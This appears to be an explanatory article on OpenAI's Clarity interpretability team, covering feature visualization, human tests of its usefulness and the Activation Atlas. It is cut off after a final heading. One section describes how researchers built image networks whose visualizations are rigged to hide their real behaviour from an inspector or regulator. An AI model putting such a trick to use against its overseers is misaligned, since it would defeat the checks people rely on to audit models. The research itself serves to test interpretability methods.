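# OpenAI's Clarity team: interpretability research as a separate safety effort, 2018–2020

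## The Clarity team, the network it studied and the terms needed

The Clarity team was a small research group at OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT. It studied what goes on inside trained neural networks, mostly ones that classify photographs, and Chris Olah led it until he left the company in December 2020. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Engineers can measure quite precisely how well a network performs and still have little idea how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability is research into what a trained network computes internally.

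OpenAI had a practical reason to support this work. Olah and Ludwig Schubert pointed out in OpenAI's March 2019 post *Introducing activation atlases* that engineers can review the paths through critical software, or even formally verify it, before they deploy it. They could do much less of this with neural networks, which made it harder to audit a network or ensure its safety where the stakes were high. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in those years and later founded Anthropic with Olah and others, counts Olah among the first to attempt a systematic research programme of this kind, though he warns that the places where he worked influence his account.

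### Members and name

OpenAI appears never to have announced the team's founding. The nearest thing to a membership list is the byline of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper published on 10 March 2020 that set out a programme for studying networks neuron by neuron. Its six authors, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. In their note on contributions, they credit "the entire Clarity team" without naming its members, so the team may have been larger.

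The same note lists each person's contribution. Olah began in 2018 to explain single neurons through the numerical connections that feed into them, and he built the first tools for doing so. Goh extended this work and found the first recurring pattern in those connections. Cammarata then took over, traced much larger groups of neurons and made the most detailed study of any one type, the neurons that detect curves. Schubert analysed neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Petrov and Carter, together with Schubert and Cammarata, built the software that the rest of the work depended on.

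Their joining dates are harder to establish. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, an online encyclopedia entry and a weak source for a date, puts Olah's move from Google Brain, Google's AI research group, to OpenAI in 2018. Olah confirms both employers on his website but gives no years. He and Schubert were certainly at OpenAI by March 2019, when Carter was still at Google; Carter had moved by March 2020. Goh wrote in an online discussion in November 2019 that he worked "in Clarity at OpenAI". For Cammarata and Petrov, the earliest firm evidence is the byline of March 2020, although Cammarata had been in contact with the others a year earlier, when a joint Google and OpenAI paper acknowledged his feedback.

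The name "Clarity team" first appears on 1 November 2019, when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on the safety of advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Hubinger's opening note mentions Olah's colleagues on "the OpenAI Clarity team", and Olah used the name himself in the comments. OpenAI's post of March 2019 names no team, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making* gives Olah's position only as member of the technical staff. The group may well have existed by then under another name or none, but the public evidence does not settle this.

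### From Google to OpenAI

Some of the work that people associate with Clarity is older than the team or came only partly from OpenAI. It began at Google with *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) refined a way of making images that excite a chosen neuron. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a joint paper by Google and OpenAI, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) arranged such images into a map of a whole layer.

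| Date | Work or event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Google |
| 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Carter, Schubert, Mordvintsev and three others | The Google period |
| 2018 | Olah's first attempts to explain neurons through their weights | Olah; employer at the time uncertain |
| 6 March 2019 | *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Joint: Google and OpenAI |
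| 2019 | Olah's keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI, with the ideas later published in *Zoom In* | OpenAI |
| 1 November 2019 | Earliest known use of the name Clarity | Hubinger's essay |
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In*, opening a series of articles called the Circuits thread | OpenAI |
| 2020 | OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue of neuron images | OpenAI |
| December 2020 | Olah leaves, and goes on to co-found Anthropic | |

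OpenAI shares credit for some of this research with people at Google. Alexander Mordvintsev of Google wrote the code behind every experiment in *Feature Visualization*. He is not an author on any Clarity paper, but in March 2020 Olah and colleagues described all their work on InceptionV1 as indebted to him. Carter, then at Google, wrote most of the 2019 joint paper and ran most of its experiments, and Ian Johnson, also at Google, supplied the original inspiration. Olah made technical and editorial contributions, and Schubert measured how well the paper's hand-made attacks on the network worked. The later work of reading a network's connections was OpenAI's own, as was the Microscope. An OpenAI study of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, came out in March 2021, after Olah had left.

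The three main articles in the table appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that Olah had co-founded. Ian Goodfellow stepped in to handle the review of the 2017 article, and Phillip Isola was acting editor for the 2019 article. Each article went to three reviewers.

### InceptionV1 and its parts

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from Google that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan", and about a hundred of these are kinds of dog. By 2020 it was old and far from the most accurate network, but the team kept studying it, much as biologists keep studying one species of fly.

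A neuron is the smallest working part of the network. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a single number, its activation. In symbols, if the incoming numbers are x₁ to xₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ, the activation is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is a constant belonging to that neuron. The "max" simply turns any negative total into zero. Take a neuron that responds to cars, with invented numbers and b set to zero. Suppose it receives 2 from a neuron that responds to car windows, 3 from one that responds to wheels and 1 from one that responds to fur, and that the weights are +1, +0.5 and −2. The total is 2 + 1.5 − 2, so the activation is 1.5. Raise the fur input to 4 and the total drops below zero, and the neuron stays silent. A positive weight lets one neuron excite another, and a negative weight lets it inhibit another.

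An algorithm sets these weights during training. The network receives a labelled photograph and produces a score for every class, and the algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After a very large number of these steps, the network classifies well, and neurons for wheels and fur have formed. Interpretability is an empirical subject because the people who built InceptionV1 specified how its neurons connect but not what any neuron should respond to.

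Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. InceptionV1 has about ten layers, each with hundreds of neurons, according to Carter's (2019) Google blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which shares its title with the joint paper. The total number of neurons in the network is usually rounded to 10,000. Most layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed4c and mixed5b, where a higher number means a later layer. Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns. Middle layers have neurons for things like eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and the last layers correspond more closely to the classes themselves.

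Activation also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs at a given place in the image, perhaps 512 of them. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the team took features to be directions in this space. Often the direction is just one of the axes, so a single neuron stands for the feature, but it can also combine several axes. For example, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to another that responds to mosaics, and the image they produced for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. The team used the word circuit to mean a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

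InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to many overlapping patches of its input. The network therefore doesn't have to learn a separate dog-ear detector for every position in a photograph where an ear might appear. A layer of 512 neurons, each applied at some 200 positions, produces about 100,000 numbers for one photograph. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used "neuron" for a unit at a single position and "channel" for the full set of positions. By 2020 the team was calling the whole channel a neuron, and this is the sense in which a layer has hundreds of neurons.

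Convolution also arranges the weights in space. Where InceptionV1 uses a five-by-five convolution, each pair of connected neurons has 25 weights between them in a small square, and each weight governs the effect of the earlier neuron firing at that position. Layer mixed4c contains a real version of the invented car neuron above. Olah and colleagues found that window features excite it from the top of its square and wheel features from the bottom. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can see from the weights roughly how a car is put together. The team's most ambitious claims came from observations like this.

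### Two questions about a trained network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing, and the Clarity team set itself a demanding version of this task. It wanted to find the mechanism, while much other work in the field looked for a simple explanation of a network's overall behaviour or marked which part of an image had led to a given answer. In the discussion under Hubinger's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what it would mean for a human-readable account of a network to be faithful to it. Goh replied that, as a working definition, the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. One could round weights or remove those that made no difference. He added that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations. Nobody had yet explained InceptionV1 by this standard, and Goh claimed only that the team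 was making progress.

"How can people judge and correct what it does?" is a different question, and one can work on it without looking inside the network. Anyone can check a summary of one paragraph, but to check a summary of a long book, a person would first have to read the book. Scalable oversight is the name for methods that help people judge the behaviour of AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. One such method, which OpenAI staff described in the recruiting post *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, uses weaker systems that handle short stretches of material to help oversee stronger systems that handle long ones. Another trains language models to spot mistakes in the output of other language models; William S, in *William S's Shortform*, recalls working on this at OpenAI after 2021. In 2020 a separate group, the Reflection team, worked on this kind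 of oversight. The two questions are related. The recruiting post says that perhaps the biggest open problem is how human overseers could use knowledge that a model had picked up in training, and a reliable way of reading a network's internals would be one answer.

Clarity's claims about what networks compute rest on four kinds of evidence of unequal strength. Optimised images show what activates a neuron most strongly, but not everything that activates it. Maps of whole networks give a broad view, but they average over a great many activations. Close study of a single circuit is slow and covers very little of the network, but it yields testable predictions, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when they edit its weights. Comparing networks helps show whether the findings hold outside InceptionV1, though in March 2020 Olah and colleagues called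 their evidence on that point anecdotal.

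## Images made to excite a neuron, and tests of whether they help people

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that excite it most. But objects often appear together in photographs, so a neuron that fires on pictures of trains may be responding to the carriages or to the rails. Feature visualization gets around this problem by using an algorithm to build a new image from scratch. Each change to the image is meant to raise the neuron's activation.

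Feature visualization grew out of DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka developed at Google in 2015. DeepDream alters an image so that it excites a whole layer of the network. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google's 2018 blog post about the article of that name, the same techniques could also show what individual neurons do. The mathematical change is small, because DeepDream raises the sum of the squares of the activations in a layer, while feature visualization usually raises the activation of one channel, averaged over all positions in the image. The idea of optimising an input for a single neuron goes back to work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009.

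### From random noise to a picture

Training adjusts a network's weights using a fixed set of photographs, while feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Because a neural network is differentiable, one can calculate how much the neuron's activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers form the gradient. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.2, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.002. If the gradient is negative, darkening the pixel raises the activation.

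The algorithm starts with random noise. It runs the noise through the network, calculates the gradient for every pixel in each of three colours, moves all of them a little in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. The image it is looking for is

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where x is an image, a(x) is the neuron's activation for that image, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the method in this general form, as a search for the most activating image with constraints added through R. Each step of the search is

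x ← x + η∇ₓ[ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels and η for the size of the step.

Researchers can replace a(x) with the activation of a neuron at a single position, or with the network's score for a whole class such as "snorkel". For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures from the raw score than from the final probability. They suspected that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make all the others unlikely, which gives an image with little of the class in it.

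### Why the first attempts produce noise

With no penalty or other precautions, the procedure produces an image full of fine texture that excites the neuron strongly but looks almost meaningless to a person. Tuning the step size doesn't fix this. These patterns seem to be closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Feature Visualization* offers only a partial explanation. Some layers of the network skip pixels as they move across the image (strided convolution) or merge small blocks of numbers into one (pooling). Passing back through these layers gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, strong at some pixels and weak at their neighbours, and the image takes on the same pattern.

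The obvious remedies are to make R(x) large when neighbouring pixels differ, or to blur the image slightly after each step. Both also suppress real edges, which many neurons respond to. Other researchers went much further and allowed only images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, could have produced. Their images were the most lifelike, but it was hard to tell which parts came from the neuron and which from the generator.

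Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on two other techniques, neither of which adds an explicit penalty to the formula. One was to alter the image at random before every step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels in any direction, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Fine noise may excite a neuron only if every pixel is in exactly the right place, so a small shift ruins the effect, whereas a picture of a dog's ear still works after the shift. In effect the algorithm maximises the average activation over many slightly altered copies of the image.

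They also changed what the algorithm adjusts. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, called its Fourier representation, with coarse waves giving broad areas of light and dark and fine ones giving grain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the coarse waves carry most of the energy. The algorithm adjusted the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that evened out this imbalance. It treated colours in a similar way, using correlations measured in the training photographs. The best possible image under the formula is the same as before, but the search takes a different path and good pictures appear sooner. They said it was hard to tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it to a different result. With every other remedy switched off, the change did reduce the fine noise. Each published image took 2,560 steps.

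A single picture can still mislead. The first image for one neuron in layer mixed4a had eyes and downward curves in it, and anyone would have guessed that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. To check for this, the researchers made several images at once and rewarded the algorithm when they differed. For each image a they calculated a table Gₐ (a Gram matrix) whose entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, added up over all positions. The table records which channels fire together and ignores where, so it works as a rough description of texture and style. They then added to the objective the term

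C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

which is higher when the tables of different images are less alike. With this diversity term, the neuron in mixed4a also produced images without eyes and one with upward curves. Fur texture now seemed the better description, and the photographs that excited the neuron mostly confirmed it. One of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. The term has side effects, because the pressure to be different can bring in unrelated details, and eyes are among those that turn up. For one neuron in mixed4e it brought out cats, foxes and cars, which made it an early example of what the team later called a polysemantic neuron.

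Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert released their code as Lucid, an open-source library that let other researchers make the same kind of image. Several of those who later tested the method used Lucid.

### What such an image is evidence of

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link between what is in the image and the neuron's firing, since the algorithm added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. This is an advantage over photographs, in which a feature may only accompany the real cause. If curves keep appearing in images made for a neuron, then curves excite it.

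The claim is slightly too strong, however, because the algorithm also responds to the transformations, the scaling and the diversity term. The stray eyes show that these can add things to the picture that have little to do with the neuron. A more serious limit is that the image shows what drives a neuron to an extreme that ordinary photographs rarely if ever reach. A group at the University of Tübingen found that synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those from even the most exciting photographs. When the group stopped the algorithm at the activation level of a photograph, the resulting images had weak colours and hardly any recognisable content. So the images that people find readable come from outside the neuron's normal range, and they leave open what it does within that range.

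### Whether the images help people

For several years, nobody had measured whether people learn anything from these images about neurons inside a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiment, in the Tübingen laboratory that had found the tenfold difference, and reported it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020; CNN stands for convolutional neural network). They used InceptionV1 and made the synthetic images with Lucid at the 2017 settings. Olah answered some of their questions about the method.

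Participants saw two photographs, one from each end of a channel's range, and had to pick the one that would excite the channel. In some trials they also saw nine synthetic reference images that strongly excited the channel and nine that strongly suppressed it. In others the references were photographs, and in a third set there were none. Ten people with some experience of such networks were tested on 45 channels. With synthetic references they chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials (±4 points), where guessing would give 50. With photographs they reached 92 per cent (±2), answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident. Without references they were close to chance.

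A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave the same ranking. The 13 participants with no particular background in the field did about as well as the 10 experts. When participants saw a single exciting reference image and no suppressing ones, scores fell to about 65 per cent for a synthetic image and 73 per cent for a photograph. The first experiment had also tested a common suspicion that published visualizations look clear because researchers pick the best ones. Channels chosen for their clarity gave slightly better results than channels chosen at random, but the difference was not statistically significant.

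The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to perform best. Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answered that the goal was to explain how a network treats natural images. That is a fair answer, but the task provides little evidence about the causal advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed, because a person can match one photograph of a bird with another without working out whether the feathers or the sky excited the neuron.

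Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Someone who knew which part of the picture mattered to the channel should be able to say which copy still excited it. Of the 323 people they recruited online, 50 in each of five groups passed the quality checks and entered the main analysis. Each group had a different kind of reference image.

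| Reference images | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | Nine feature visualizations |
| Natural | Nine strongly exciting photographs |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four visualizations |
| Blurred | Photographs blurred except for the most important patch |
| None | Only the two test images |

People with no references were right 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67 per cent, and all the other kinds of reference gave 66 or 67. Two of the researchers took the test themselves, knowing how it worked, and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. Simple rules did nearly as well as the references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63 per cent, and so did choosing the one where the square covered the plainer region. The visualizations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, on the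 task where they should have had the clearest advantage. The test is also flawed, because a square of fixed size often covers too much or too little of whatever activates the channel.

These results concerned one network from 2014, around which the method had been developed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the earlier task to test nine networks and 767 neurons. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the number of training images from 1 million to 400 million. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets improved interpretability. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs were somewhat harder. In every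 network tested with both kinds of image, photographs helped people more than visualizations did.

The usual settings suited InceptionV1, so to make the comparison fair they wrote a procedure that chose the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term separately for each neuron. Synthetic images were more useful in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, as one would expect if fine noise is part of the problem, but photographs were still much more useful there too. They left out visualizations of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because they found no sound way to make them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, proposed a method for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

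The most worrying result came when the researchers made the task slightly harder. For two of the networks, they took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of each neuron's activation instead of from the very ends of its range. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. What people had learned from the synthetic images applied to very little beyond the most extreme photographs.

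Overlapping groups of researchers in Tübingen ran all three experiments, so the results are not independent confirmations. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a doubt about the task used in 2020 and 2023, because participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the neuron responds to. If the suppressing references all show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, they can simply choose the other photograph. The paper's control experiment replaces the exciting references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, people would then score 50 per cent, and anything above that would come from grouping similar images. The earlier scores may therefore overstate how much people understood. The ranking of photographs above synthetic images is less in doubt, because photographs also did better in the 2020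 version that had no suppressing references.

Better images may still be possible. *VITAL* (2025) tested a newer visualization method on 58 people. They rated how well an image matched a given word and how well it matched photographs that excite the same neuron, and they described images in their own words. The new method did best on all three tasks and on a version of the older choice task. But it was compared only with other ways of making synthetic images, so the result doesn't overturn the finding about photographs. Researchers still use the method from 2017. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used it as one of the baselines in an online experiment with 191 participants, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) used it to picture directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "pool table".

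### Networks that produce misleading images

An image might be easy to read and still misrepresent the neuron. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this happens, aiming to change a neuron's visualization completely while leaving its behaviour on photographs unchanged.

They began with InceptionV1 and two of its neurons, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to doughnuts (D). They then trained a small classifier, E, to tell photographs from visualizations. This is easy, because a visualization starts as noise and looks artificial at every stage. E gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. Three more units complete the arrangement, and with k as a very large number they work roughly as follows:

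B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B drops to zero and A copies the feather neuron. When someone runs feature visualization on A, E is 0, so C drops to zero and A copies the doughnut neuron. The algorithm then produces an image of a doughnut, although A never responds to doughnuts in photographs. The researchers repeated this for every neuron in the last layer and could shuffle all the visualizations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The drop came from the classifier, which was right 99.5 per cent of the time.

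A second method needed no classifier. In another network, ResNet-50, the researchers added to each neuron of one layer an extra component that stayed at zero unless activation exceeded the highest level that photographs had produced. The method relies on the gap in activation that the Tübingen group had measured three years earlier. With this change, the images made to excite the layer's 512 neurons all looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

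Both constructions require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues imagined a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, but accepted that this may rarely be plausible. They meant the constructions mainly as proof that visualizations need not reflect a network's ordinary behaviour, and then looked for the same mismatch in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used visualizations from the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. They reasoned that if the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the two in every layer, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of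 the network and rose only in the last third.

This is stronger evidence than the doctored networks because nobody had tampered with anything. However, it covers only visualizations of whole classes, and the Clarity team worked mainly on neurons in the middle of the network. The same check is harder to run on those neurons because nobody knows in advance which photographs to compare. The researchers acknowledged that some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, but they objected that the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

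The paper's last argument is mathematical. A visualization shows the input at which a function reaches its maximum, and perhaps also the one at which it reaches its minimum. For almost any kind of function, there is another with the same maximum and minimum that behaves quite differently everywhere else. If a neuron responds most to an image of a dog's head, for example, a photograph of a fox might excite it strongly or not at all. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting responses from the two extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of the range. There is no guarantee even for the easier task of predicting whether the response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

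The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks seem to be much more orderly. Participants in the 2020 study faced something close to the easier question, with test images from the far ends of the range, and answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references. The proof does rule out trusting a visualization without any other knowledge of the network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should use visualizations to explore and form guesses, confirm those guesses by other means, and always look at dataset examples as well.

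### Images alongside other evidence

The Clarity team already followed the last piece of advice, and the researchers who gave it cited the team's work as a source. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. In 2020 the team argued that a visualization shows that something causes the neuron to fire, while dataset examples show whether the neuron does the same on real photographs and whether it also responds to something else. Olah and colleagues considered the two together quite a strong argument. For the neurons that detect curves, they gave seven arguments, starting with visualization and including tests with artificial stimuli and tests based on the weights. They acknowledged that such a neuron might still occasionally respond to something they had not found.

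Visualizations and dataset examples together defend against deliberate deception better than either does alone. The doctored neuron A looks like a doughnut detector in its visualization, but the photographs that excite it show feathers. Anyone who compares the two will notice that something is wrong, and reading the weights will reveal the classifier. The defence is incomplete because other researchers have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out.

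There is less support for the idea that photographs and visualizations make each other more informative. In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues expected the mixed group, which saw five photographs and four visualizations, to benefit from both, but it scored no higher than the others. Those participants took between four and nine seconds over each answer, whereas the Clarity team said it had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons. None of the experiments tested what someone can learn by studying a neuron that slowly, with the weights available to check each guess.

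## Maps and catalogues of whole networks: Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

Studying each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 for a week would take one person almost two centuries. To view a whole network, researchers need tools that show much more at once, in less detail. OpenAI's researchers helped build two. The Activation Atlas, a joint project with Google from March 2019, maps what one layer represents. OpenAI Microscope, from April 2020, has an entry for every neuron in several networks.

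### Activation grids

The atlas grew out of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article that Google researchers published in March 2018. Feature visualization had mostly pictured neurons one at a time, but many neurons fire together at any spot in a photograph. The network outputs a list of activations for every position in a layer, and the researchers made one image from each list to show the neurons' combined activity. Side by side, these images form an activation grid, which shows what the layer detects in each part of the photograph. In the grid for a Labrador, floppy ears are visible. The researchers drew cells larger where the activations were stronger.

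They preferred images to words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several detectors for floppy ears, which differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it.

The article also estimated how much each detection mattered to the network's answer, which it called attribution. The researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the score for a class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window neuron has an activation of 3 and that each extra unit would add 0.2 to the score for "streetcar". Its attribution to "streetcar" is then 0.6. For the whole list of activations h at one position, the attributions add up to

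A_c = Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂s_c/∂hᵢ

where s_c is the network's raw score for class c. The formula treats the rest of the network as a straight line. That is nearly true between neighbouring layers and less true over longer distances. Other researchers had already found many attribution methods unreliable, as the article conceded. Its answer was that attribution between high-level features and the output had been much more consistent than attribution to pixels, but this was the researchers' experience and not a measurement.

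An activation grid shows how a layer responds to a single photograph. To learn what the layer represents in general, a person would have to compare thousands of grids, which people are bad at.

### From a million photographs to one map

The atlas combines the grids. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues ran a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set through InceptionV1. From each photograph they kept the activations at one random position in the layer, avoiding the edges. This gave them a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each, although they found that 100,000 lists were often enough.

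An algorithm called UMAP then placed each list on a flat surface, usually putting lists that are similar in 512 dimensions close together. Next, the researchers drew a grid over the surface and averaged the lists in each cell.

Finally, they turned each average into an image by feature inversion. The search starts from noise, as it does for a single neuron, but it aims at a particular mixture of neurons. If v is the average and h is the list of activations that the image produces at some position, the usual aim would be to make h·v as large as possible. (The product h·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) An image can score well on this by exciting a few of the neurons enormously and ignoring the others. Carter and colleagues got better pictures by maximising

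(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The cosine is largest when h has the same proportions as v, so the formula gives more weight to getting the mixture right. It also helped to rescale the activations so that they varied about equally in every direction. The researchers did not fully understand why.

Activation Atlas labels each cell with the class it most supports, found by calculating how much each list of activations in the cell contributes to each of the 1,000 classes and averaging the results. The labels are fairly reliable in mixed5b, the last of these layers, because the class scores depend linearly on its activations. In early layers, the attributions are tiny and the labels are close to arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence of the class. Making an atlas takes between several minutes and several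 hours of computing.

### What the map shows

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer near the middle of the network, animal heads fill the top left corner. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and water. Fruit, sorted mostly by colour, and a large region of text appear elsewhere. The water cells support the classes "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" although no animal is visible in them, so the network evidently uses water as evidence for the animals that live in it.

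People take up a sizeable region of the atlas, even though very few ImageNet classes are about people. The cells in this region support classes for things people hold or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The skin colour in these images is quite uniform, which an accuracy score would not reveal. Carter and colleagues suspected the training photographs were the cause.

Atlases of successive layers show concepts separating. Layer mixed4a has a vague region for mammals, and by mixed4b people and other animals are separate. Some concepts later merge. In mixed4c, sand and water are distinct, and both support the classification "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single image combines them.

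One can also fade out every cell that does not support a chosen class. For "fireboat", this leaves three clusters in mixed4d, showing windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, but the background helps tell the two apart, since streetcars appear with buildings and fireboats with water. A separate atlas for a single class gives an even clearer view. According to Carter's blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the "ibex" atlas contains rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur, and the "artichoke" atlas contains purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossom.

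### Pasting objects into photographs

People see patterns in all sorts of pictures, so Carter and colleagues made predictions from the atlas and tested them. They took two similar classes and arranged the atlas's images by how much more each supported the first class than the second. Then they looked for an image that seemed out of place, found a real object that resembled it, and pasted the object into a corner of a photograph. If they had read the atlas correctly, the network would change its classification of the photograph.

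| Class of the photograph | Pasted object | Expected new answer | Clue in the atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Something round, shiny and metallic | Scuba diver | An image that mainly supports "steam locomotive" and seems to double as an air tank |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | An image that fits both red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | A noodle-like image that mainly supports "carbonara" |

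As predicted, a small baseball changed the network's answer from whale to "great white shark". When the researchers enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball". The noodles did less to lower the score for "frying pan". They had also appeared nearer the middle of the atlas's comparison of the two classes, where an image favours neither class by much, so the atlas gave some indication of the effect's strength as well as its direction.

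To see whether these were lucky cases, the researchers tried sets of ten pasted objects on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The network switched to the intended class in about two photographs in five. When they chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, it switched in about half. This second figure is slightly inflated because each photograph got several attempts. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check whether an object worked merely by covering part of the picture. OpenAI's own post gave success rates of 45 per cent for the noodles and 93 per cent for the best attacks.

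OpenAI distinguished two kinds of fault here. The baseball works because one feature serves two purposes, while the noodles work because the network relies on something that tends to accompany woks but doesn't make anything a wok. OpenAI pointed out that errors involving fairness and bias are similar in structure to the second kind. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles, but they did not report a count that would settle it.

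The experiment is decent evidence that inspection can find faults that ordinary testing misses. Hardly any test set contains a whale next to a baseball, and the researchers say the atlas revealed these weaknesses before they knew to look for them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an inspector would find most of a network's faults. Carter and colleagues chose which classes to compare, and they warned that some comparisons reveal nothing and that acting on what some images suggest has no effect. They report how often the attacks succeeded but not how often their own guesses were right, and they tested only one network. Patches that an algorithm designs to fool a network work far more reliably than these attacks, and the researchers thought a more systematic search would probably find weaknesses better than a person with an atlas. An auditor could reasonably use an atlas to decide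 what to test, but a clean-looking atlas would be a poor reason to approve a network.

### Where the map misleads

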